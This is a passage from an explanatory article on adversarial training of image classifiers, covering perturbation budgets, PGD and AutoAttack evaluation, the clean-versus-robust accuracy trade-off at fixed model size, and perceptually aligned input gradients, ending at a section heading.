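# Side effects of adversarial training on calibration, interpretability and generalization at fixed model size

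## Adversarial training and why model size is held fixed

Adversarial training trains machine-learning models, mostly image classifiers, on inputs altered to make them fail. Researchers developed it as a defence, because a model trained on such inputs makes fewer mistakes when an attacker supplies them. It also changes models in ways not obviously related to attacks. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that robust classifiers were less accurate on ordinary images, but that their learned features lined up better with human perception. Since then researchers have asked whether robustness also makes a model's confidence match its accuracy more closely, or improves its performance on images unlike those in its training data. These are causal questions, and simply comparing robust and non-robust models will often give the wrong answer.

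### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately changed so that a model gets it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly. They shifted its pixel values by 0.007 on the network's own scale, which is about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record. The two images look the same to a person. GoogLeNet labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered copy a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the images.

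Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect using a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker moves every pixel value by the same tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every change raises the total, so the total rises by ε × m × n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With ε at 0.007 and weights averaging 0.01 in size, the total rises by about 10.5, which can easily change the classifier's decision. Random noise of the same size changes the total far less, because its effects on the total mostly cancel.

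Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Instead of the weights, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss (the number that training reduces) with respect to each pixel value. The gradient shows whether to raise or lower each pixel to make the model's answer worse. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step in that direction. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

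Researchers define "slightly" by choosing a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make in that norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker can change every value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 steps on the brightness scale. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker can make a few large changes or many small ones.

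Budgets in the two norms are on different scales. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives a change of ℓ2 length about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes, the ranking uses an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. These budgets are conventions from earlier work and are small enough that the correct label should stay the same.

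### One step of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L small over inputs x and their correct labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, placed an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

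This is the min-max objective. For each input, the attacker looks for the change δ, within the budget, that makes the loss as large as possible (the inner maximization). Training then adjusts the parameters to minimize the average of this worst-case loss over the data distribution D (the outer minimization).

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which is in effect the fast gradient sign method repeated in small steps:

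$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π projects the image back into the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

Their recipe for CIFAR-10 has a budget of 8 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, with seven steps of size 2. In each training step, the program draws a batch of images and adds a random change, within the budget, to each. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value and moves each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. For example, a pixel value that was originally 120 and that the random change moved to 123 might go to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128, the edge of the allowed range. After seven rounds, the program feeds the altered images to the network with their original labels and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. It then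 discards those images and repeats the attack on the updated network with the next batch.

Each step of this training takes eight gradient computations, seven for the attack and one for the weight update, compared with one in ordinary training. Training with a faster attack can fail, though. When Mądry and colleagues used the one-step method at larger perturbation budgets, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of altered images it produced but had no resistance to PGD. The evidence that PGD itself is good enough is empirical. When they started it from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Gradient-based search could still miss a worse example.

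### Measuring robust accuracy

A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change the budget allows. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, as Croce and colleagues point out, so researchers instead run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, since a better attack might have caused the model to misclassify some of those inputs.

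Measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy under the one-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Some defences also interfere with the attack without making the model harder to fool. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of PGD evaluation, describes the best-known form, gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients that an attacker would follow.

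Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how easily masking can arise. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers. When a model assigns nearly all its probability to the correct class, that gradient shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's raw output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of its decisions. PGD's second weakness is its fixed step size, which someone has to choose and which heavily affects whether the attack succeeds.

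Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest change to the input that causes a mistake. The fourth uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. They ran the suite on more than 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for almost all of them, including 13 models for which it was more than 10 percentage points lower.

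They offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, and it can still overestimate robustness. Croce and colleagues describe a defence whose reported robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack, and to 7.4% when the gradient-free attack was restarted 30 times. Even so, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the current standard tool. Robust accuracies from older papers that used only PGD are probably somewhat too high and are not directly comparable with AutoAttack figures.

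### The trouble with comparing different models

Even with a trustworthy measure of robustness, it is hard to tell from a collection of models whether more robust models are better calibrated or easier to interpret because of their robustness, since models differ in many ways at once. Two neighbouring entries on the RobustBench leaderboard illustrate this. One has a robust accuracy of 60.27% and the other 60.04%, but the first is a deeper network trained with ten million additional synthetic images. If the two also differed in calibration, it would be unclear whether the training method, the extra images or the architecture was responsible.

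Model size is a particular concern because it directly affects robustness. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks withstood one-step attacks better even with ordinary training, and that small networks sometimes learned nothing useful from adversarial training and gave every image the same label. Larger models and models with more training also tend to score higher on many other tests.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how far this goes for AI safety benchmarks. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and extracted the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores along which the models varied most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as a capabilities score. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched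 their ranking by capabilities score.

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capabilities. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A model that does well on ETHICS will probably do well on TruthfulQA too, but greater general capability would produce the same pattern, so this is no evidence that moral knowledge makes a model truthful.

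By contrast, among 63 adversarially trained image classifiers, accuracy on ImageNet had a correlation of −41.8% with accuracy under PGD attacks, so the more accurate classifiers tended to be less robust. Robustness of this kind is evidently not a by-product of general ability. Correlations across models can still mislead, though, because a third factor can also hide a real effect or reverse its sign.

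More recent work on language models adds reasons for caution. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. One widely used test of social bias produced model rankings closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. Small samples can also mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) first found an apparent trade-off between two agent-safety benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models.

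### Matched pairs and ε series

The remedy is to keep the architecture and change only the training method. A matched pair consists of two models with the same architecture and size, one trained in the ordinary way (the standard model) and one trained adversarially. If the adversarially trained model is better calibrated, its size cannot be the reason. Holding the model fixed also makes some measurements easier to interpret. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score, a common measure of the quality of probability estimates, mostly tracks accuracy in comparisons of different models, but may isolate calibration in comparisons of calibration techniques on a single model.

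Early experiments on handwritten digits show how a change in model size can obscure the effect of adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues began with a network of 240 units per layer, which had a test error of 0.94% without adversarial training. When they enlarged it to 1,600 units per layer and trained it adversarially, the error fell to an average of 0.78%. That drop combines the effects of size and adversarial training. The enlarged network had an error of 1.14% without adversarial training, so the improvement at equal size was more than twice as large. Even this comparison is only roughly matched, because they also changed the rule for when to stop training.

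A single pair shows the effect of one budget. An ε series covers several budgets by training the same architecture at each one, with the standard model at ε = 0. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) built the fullest such series in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They trained four sizes of residual network, a common type of image classifier, from scratch on ImageNet at nine ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. They also trained three of the four sizes at five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Every model had the same batch size, learning-rate schedule and 90 passes through the data.

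Networks trained at a series of budgets can show whether an effect grows steadily with the budget, levels off or reverses. A standard network and a single adversarially trained one cannot. For example, the 50-layer network's clean accuracy was 75.80% at ε = 0, 75.59% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 and 56.13% at a budget of 5. Comparing only the first two would have suggested that adversarial training barely reduces clean accuracy.

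When nine robust models are compared with one standard model, the best of the nine may outperform the standard model by chance. Salman and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the budget with one set of random seeds and reporting results from a separate set.

Even when model size is fixed, adversarial training changes the images a network learns from, the amount of computation used in training and usually the network's accuracy on clean images. Any of these changes could produce a difference that looks like an effect of robustness.

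## The loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs

Adversarially trained image classifiers usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than standard classifiers of the same size. On CIFAR-10, at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, their accuracy is often about ten percentage points lower. Researchers disagree about whether robustness requires this loss or better training would remove it.

### Clean accuracy at different budgets

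Tsipras and colleagues trained standard and robust versions of the same networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with its classes merged into broad animal groups such as dogs, birds and insects. With the full training sets, clean accuracy generally fell as the perturbation budget grew. Their standard CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 92.20%. The table shows its clean accuracy after adversarial training at six budgets.

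| Budget | Clean accuracy, robust network | Accuracy under attack, standard network | Accuracy under attack, robust network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ 2/255 | 89.64% | 0.99% | 69.92% |
| ℓ∞ 4/255 | 86.54% | 0.08% | 57.79% |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 79.57% | 0.00% | 41.93% |
| ℓ2 20/255 | 91.77% | 45.60% | 84.70% |
| ℓ2 80/255 | 88.38% | 8.80% | 68.69% |
| ℓ2 320/255 | 75.75% | 3.30% | 39.76% |

At the smallest ℓ2 budget, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point and nearly doubled accuracy under attack. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it lowered clean accuracy by 12.6 points. On MNIST digits, which are much easier to classify, clean accuracy fell only from 99.31% to 97.37%, even when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

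Tsipras and colleagues left half of each training batch unaltered to test whether the robust networks did worse on unaltered images only because they had never trained on any. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 79.57% to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.93% to 37.56%.

The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy also depended on the amount of training data. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on only a small number of images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As they added images, the advantage shrank, and eventually the standard networks overtook the robust ones. The early gain matched a popular view that adversarial training is a strong form of data augmentation (adding altered copies of training images so that a network learns to ignore irrelevant changes) and so should improve clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues thought that a network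 with little data cannot learn a good classifier anyway, so making it insensitive to small pixel changes helps guide it. They suggested that the early gain was weaker on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet because this insensitivity matters less for those tasks.

### A task in which the loss is unavoidable

To explain the reversal, Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial task in which accuracy and robustness provably conflict. Each example has a label y, one strong feature x₁ and d weak features:

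$$y\in\{-1,+1\},\qquad x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases},\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

Suppose that p is 0.95, d is 900 and η is 0.1. The strong feature is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 54% of the time, but the average of all 900 is much more informative. For a positive example, the average has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1/30, so its mean is three standard deviations above zero. A classifier that uses only the sign of the average is therefore right about 99.9% of the time.

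Now suppose an attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.2. The attacker subtracts 0.2 from every weak feature of a positive example, which moves the mean of the average from 0.1 to −0.1. The same classifier's accuracy is now about 0.1%. The strong feature only drops from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps its sign. A classifier that uses the strong feature alone is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

A cleverer combination of the features cannot escape the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

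$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker whose budget is at least 2η. With p at 0.95 the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy at most 76%.

The proof depends on the attacker's ability to make examples from opposite classes look alike. A negative example with a wrong strong feature has a strong feature of +1 and weak features with a mean of −0.1. An accurate classifier has to rely on the weak features and output −1. An attacker can shift the weak features of a positive example with a correct strong feature so that it looks exactly the same, and the classifier then wrongly outputs −1. Examples with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy misclassifies at most a fifth of them, even if all its errors fall there. It therefore correctly classifies at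 most a fifth of the attacked examples with a correct strong feature. Those make up 95% of the data, so they contribute at most 19 percentage points to its accuracy under attack.

More training data would not help, because even a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution would have to give up accuracy on ordinary inputs to gain robustness. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that adversarial training of a common type of linear classifier puts all the weight on the strong feature when the weak features are made slightly more informative.

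A linear classifier trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens showed a similar pattern. After standard training, it gave weight to pixels only very weakly related to the label. After adversarial training, it ignored every pixel whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold set by the perturbation budget. This suggests that the artificial task is relevant to real images, though the evidence comes from handwritten digits and a linear classifier, which are much simpler than photographs and deep networks.

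### Mislabelled and atypical training images

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, offered an explanation based on individual training images. They compared 50-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 at ℓ2 budgets of 0, 0.25 and 1. As the budget rose, clean test accuracy fell from 95.25% to 92.77% and then to 81.62%. Accuracy on the unaltered training images fell by similar amounts, from 99.98% to 97.23% and then to 86.03%, so the robust networks had failed to fit some of the images they were trained on.

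Some training images have wrong labels. A standard network trained for long enough will fit nearly all of them, including a cat labelled as a dog. Fitting that image creates a small region among the cat images that the network labels "dog", and an attacker can alter other cat images so that they fall into it. Sanyal and colleagues proved that when the data cluster tightly enough, even a low rate of wrong labels makes any classifier that fits the whole training set vulnerable on a large share of inputs. Adversarial training works against such regions because it penalizes a network whenever its prediction changes near a training image.

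To test this, they gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. A standard network reached 100% accuracy on the altered training set. An adversarially trained one misclassified 997 images, of which 994 had random labels. But about 9,000 of the 60,000 training images had random labels, so the adversarially trained network still fitted around 8,000 of them, including some 900 that would have drawn the correct label by chance. Adversarial training reduced the memorization of wrong labels, but the network still memorized most of them.

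Failing to fit wrong labels should not hurt clean accuracy, but a network cannot easily distinguish a mislabelled image from a correctly labelled image of something atypical, such as an unusual kind of cat. If similar atypical images appear in the test set, a network that memorized the training example will classify them correctly. Sanyal and colleagues found pairs of nearly identical training and test images that the standard network classified correctly and the robust network got wrong. They also measured self-influence, which is how much a network's chance of classifying a training image correctly depends on having trained on that image. It was higher than average for the training images that only the robust network misclassified, as one would expect if those images were atypical. These results are good evidence that the mechanism exists, but they do not show how much of the 13.6-point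 loss at the largest budget it accounts for, and the researchers found the image pairs by searching manually.

### TRADES and the choice between clean and robust accuracy

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, developed a training method that makes the trade-off adjustable. They split robust error into clean error and boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a loss term for each:

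$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}L(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image x. The second penalizes the network when its output on an altered copy x′ differs from its output on the original, whether or not the original output was correct. Raising 1/λ puts more weight on robustness.

On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network, Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5. Clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 87.01% and then 81.72%, while accuracy under PGD rose from 26.53% to 44.68% and then 50.64%. The second increase was a much worse tradeoff, adding 6 points of robustness for a loss of about 5 points of clean accuracy, compared with 18 points for a loss of about 4 in the first.

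They also compared TRADES with Mądry and colleagues' method on a wide residual network, WRN-34-10 (34 layers, each ten times the usual width). Mądry and colleagues' method gave 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% accuracy under PGD. TRADES with 1/λ at 1 gave 88.64% and 49.14%, so at least a little of the earlier method's loss in clean accuracy was due to how it trained the network. With 1/λ at 6, robust accuracy rose to 56.61% and clean accuracy fell to 84.92%, compared with 95.29% for a normally trained network of the same architecture.

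### Whether image classes are far enough apart

A curve like the one Zhang and colleagues measured shows the trade-off between accuracy and robustness for a particular method. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) examined whether any classifier could avoid this trade-off, and concluded that it is not inherent in real image data.

"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" measured the ℓ∞ distance between each image and the nearest training image of a different class. In CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the smallest distance was 0.212 between two training images and 0.220 between a test image and a training image. The usual attack budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, so moving two images towards each other by that amount would close less than a third of the distance between them. The smallest distance between training images of different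 classes was also at least three times the usual budget for each dataset in MNIST, Restricted ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, after excluding a handful of duplicated or very noisy images from the last two.

If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, then a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes smaller than r. It assigns each image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. An image changed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier's answer stays the same. Based on measured distances, r appears to be about 0.106 for CIFAR-10, well above the largest change an attacker is allowed to make.

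The task Tsipras and colleagues constructed lacks this property. Its weak features follow normal distributions, which have no outer limit, so examples of the two classes can lie arbitrarily close together. Their theorem also requires a budget of at least 2η, which is enough to move the weak features of one class's average example to the other class's average. Yang and colleagues argued that real budgets are far smaller relative to the distance between classes.

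This proof answers the claim that no classifier can be both accurate and robust, but it doesn't show that anyone can train one, because its classifier needs a complete list of the images that could belong to each class. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes this objection precise with a "No Free Robustness" theorem. The theorem describes a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists, and in which a learning algorithm can always find a perfectly accurate one because the sign of a single feature determines the label. It shows that even under these conditions, an algorithm may be unable to learn a classifier that is both robust and accurate.

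Some of the conflict at this budget may also come from rewarding networks for labels that no longer fit the attacked images, which a better training method would not fix. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from model size, the number of training images and the quality of the synthetic images. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%. From a small experiment with people, they estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer look like the class on their original label. Yang and colleagues' ideal classifier, which uses only pixel distance, would still give such an image its original label, and a robustness test would count that as correct even though a person would disagree.

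Yang and colleagues blamed the remaining loss on poor generalization, meaning a large gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of unaltered training images correctly but only 83.51% of test images, where the standard network reached 93.81%. This is quite different from what Sanyal and colleagues saw. Yang and colleagues' network fitted almost every training image, presumably including the mislabelled and atypical ones, and still lost ten points on the test set, so a failure to memorize such images cannot be the whole explanation.

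If poor generalization is the problem, standard remedies for it should help. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. On images of house numbers, adding dropout to robust self-training, which combines clean and robust losses, raised clean accuracy from 92.39% to 95.19%, within 1.5 points of the best standard network, and accuracy under PGD from 51.39% to 55.22%. But on CIFAR-10, the best clean accuracy among robust networks with dropout was 86.43%, more than seven points below the standard network.

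### Extra and synthetic data

More training data is another remedy, and on CIFAR-10 it has helped far more than dropout. The RobustBench leaderboard lists several adversarially trained networks with the same architecture, WRN-70-16, and different amounts of synthetic data, which are images produced by a generative model. Without extra data, clean accuracy was 85.29% and robust accuracy 57.14%. With a million synthetic images, they were 88.54% and 64.20%, and with 50 million they were 93.25% and 70.69%. Clean and robust accuracy thus rose together, by about 8 and 13.6 points, at a fixed model size. The entries come from different papers whose training recipes differ in other ways, so the extra data may not account for the whole gain.

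Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task does not predict this, because in it a classifier at the limit can gain robustness only by giving up clean accuracy, however much data it has. The CIFAR-10 networks of 2018 were evidently far from that limit. Tsipras and colleagues also found that more data favours standard training, but they compared it with adversarial training only up to the size of the original training sets. Researchers have since used synthetic data to train adversarially on much larger sets.

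Synthetic data also helps small networks. On the same leaderboard, an 18-layer network trained with 100 million synthetic images has a clean accuracy of 87.35% and a robust accuracy of 58.50%. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), which proposes a training method aimed at the trade-off, reports 82.63% and 51.00% for the same type of network. This is a modest improvement on ReBAT, a strong rival method that reached 82.09% and 50.72%. In the same comparison, a version of ReBAT trained against a larger attack budget in its later stages gained only 0.2 points of robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy dropped to 77.57%.

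### Training schemes that raise clean accuracy

Another approach is to restrict what the attacker may change during training. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) reasoned that adversarial training destroys fragile but useful details, many of which lie in the parts of the image that matter most for recognizing the object. Their method marks the pixels in those parts and leaves them unchanged when it generates adversarial examples. Either people or another network can mark the pixels. For CIFAR-10, they used an adversarially trained network to mark the smallest set of pixels that accounted for half of its input gradient. At test time, the attacker could change any pixel.

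Preserving the marked pixels gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training in every comparison. The gain was largest on photographs of 200 bird species, where fine details matter. A 50-layer network trained in the standard way was right 73.72% of the time. Accuracy fell to 34.63% with ordinary adversarial training and to 57.21% when the marked pixels were preserved.

The results only partly support the title's claim about robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a wide residual network, the method raised clean accuracy from 83.85% to 86.07%, and accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 1/255 from 80.07% to 81.26%. At 8/255, the budget used in training, robust accuracy fell from 45.52% to 36.50%. For the bird photographs, it fell from 4.59% to 1.64%. With an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 74.39% to 82.34% and robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 28.40% to 35.10%.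 But that baseline is weak, since other methods reach 51% robust accuracy with a similar network and no synthetic data.

Redgrave and Czajka argued that small perturbation budgets deserve more attention because people can often spot larger changes. In their survey, 330 people noticed changes at 8/255 more than 80% of the time and nearly always missed those at 1/255. This is a reasonable argument for choosing a different point on the trade-off, and most of their results are best read that way.

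Summary scores can blur this distinction. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares a new method with nine others on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, using an 18-layer network. It ranks the methods by the mean of clean and AutoAttack accuracy, and the new method comes first. A method can also raise this mean by giving up one point of robust accuracy for two of clean accuracy, so the two accuracies should be read separately.

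### The gap that remains at equal size

As of April 2026, the best single network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It is one of Bartoldson and colleagues' models, a very large network trained with 300 million synthetic images. A modified version of it first scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack cut that to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, the RobustBench leader had 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. Neither leaderboard had an entry newer than 2024.

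The table compares robust networks with standard networks of the same architecture. The robust figures are from RobustBench. The standard figures are from RobustBench, Zhang and colleagues and, for CIFAR-100, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much accuracy networks lose when made robust.

| Data set and network | Synthetic images | Clean, standard | Clean, robust | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost |
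|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 (TRADES) | None | 95.29% | 84.92% | 53.08% | 10.4 points |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | None | 95.29% | 88.71% | 57.81% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 94.78% | 92.44% | 67.31% | 2.3 points |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 10 million | 94.78% | 93.69% | 63.89% | 1.1 points |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 50 million | 80.75% | 73.85% | 39.18% | 6.9 points |

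On CIFAR-10, the loss has shrunk from about ten points to one or two. The networks in each pair match only in architecture, because the standard ones were trained without synthetic images, which might have improved them too. The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. Bunzel uses a published accuracy of 96.00% for a standard WRN-28-10, which would add 1.2 points to each of those two losses.

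Bunzel made the same kind of comparison for nearly all of the 186 robust models listed on RobustBench. About half of the comparisons used a standard model with exactly the same architecture, and the rest used a related one. In the same-architecture comparisons, the average loss of standard accuracy was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, 4.0 points on CIFAR-10 at the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. These averages include many older models, so they overstate the loss from the best current methods. However, many of the ImageNet baselines were trained with early recipes that have since been improved, so the true loss there is probably larger.

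Some of the systems with the highest clean accuracy on the leaderboards combine a standard network with a robust one. One such system reaches 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 85.21% and 38.72% on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is ten points higher than that of the best single robust network. The system runs two large networks and a smaller one that mixes their outputs, so this result does not show that a single network of fixed size could do the same.

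## Input gradients that people can read

An input gradient measures how a model's output would respond to a slight increase in each pixel value of an image. It contains one number per pixel value, so researchers can draw it as a picture of the same size. This picture usually looks like static for a standard image classifier, but it tends to show the object's outline for an adversarially trained classifier with the same architecture. Researchers call input gradients perceptually aligned when they show features that people associate with the class. Several kinds of robust training produce perceptually aligned gradients, but it is less clear whether these gradients help make a network robust or are a by-product of something else that does.

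### What changes in the picture

Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the input for standard and robust networks of the same architecture. They processed the gradients only by clipping extreme values and rescaling the rest for display. The standard networks' gradients had no recognizable pattern, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features. The robust networks were trained against small perturbations, which on CIFAR-10 were limited to 4/255 per pixel value for one network and an ℓ2 length of 0.314 over the whole image for another.

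They then used PGD to follow each network's gradient from a CIFAR-10 test image, raising the loss as far as possible within an ℓ2 distance of 4.7, which is 15 times the training budget. With a standard network, the result looked like a noisy copy of the original. With a robust network, it often looked like an image of a different class, and blending it with the original gave a smooth and plausible transition.

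Tsipras and colleagues suggested that adversarial training makes input gradients readable because people ignore small changes to pixel values, and a network trained to ignore the same changes has to rely on larger features that people can also see. They called their gradient experiments "only exploratory", and their evidence was example pictures.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, later measured the difference in published ImageNet models with the same architecture, Swin-B, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches). The absolute values of the loss gradient added up to 3,892 on average for the standard model and 37 for the adversarially trained one. The correlation between the size of the gradient at a pixel and the strength of the image's edges there, measured on logarithmic scales,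 was −0.44 in a standard Swin-B and +0.57 in an adversarially trained one, so the standard network was most sensitive in flat regions of the image and the robust network along edges.

### Image synthesis with a single classifier

If a robust network's gradient shows how to make an image look more like a dog, following it should produce pictures of dogs. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, using an adversarially trained 50-layer residual network. To create an image of a given class, they drew a random starting point from a normal distribution fitted to the pixel values of that class's training images. They then used PGD to lower the network's loss for the class while keeping the image within a fixed ℓ2 distance of the starting point. Earlier attempts with standard classifiers had needed extra rules or a second network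 to keep the results looking natural.

The robust classifier's images were recognizable and varied, although it was only 45% accurate on ImageNet. Their Inception Score was 259.0, compared with 233.1 for BigGAN, then the leading purpose-built image generator. The Inception Score is high when another classifier labels the images confidently and the labels vary. The robust classifier did much worse than BigGAN on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, at 36.0 compared with 7.4 (lower is better).

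Santurkar and colleagues gave a good reason to discount the first result. Their images are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so the classifier used to compute the Inception Score is likely to label them with high confidence. On CIFAR-10 the method scored 7.5, below BigGAN's 9.22. The experiment still shows that the robust classifier's gradients carry a lot of information about what each class looks like.

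The same procedure filled in missing parts of photographs, turned sketches into realistic images and sharpened low-resolution pictures. The sharpened pictures looked crisper around the object than those produced by ordinary interpolation, but were only slightly closer to the originals (a signal-to-noise ratio of 21.53 compared with 21.30). The procedure depends on what the network has learned. Santurkar and colleagues had difficulty with ℓ∞-robust classifiers trained only to tell horses from zebras, and noted that a network can solve this simple task by relying on the background.

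Adversarial training has a similar effect on networks that label every pixel instead of the whole image. Sandoval-Segura (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, used adversarially trained networks of this kind to fill in missing image regions plausibly. The evidence is weaker than a comparison of matched networks would be, because limited computing power cut the adversarial training short.

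### How researchers judge alignment

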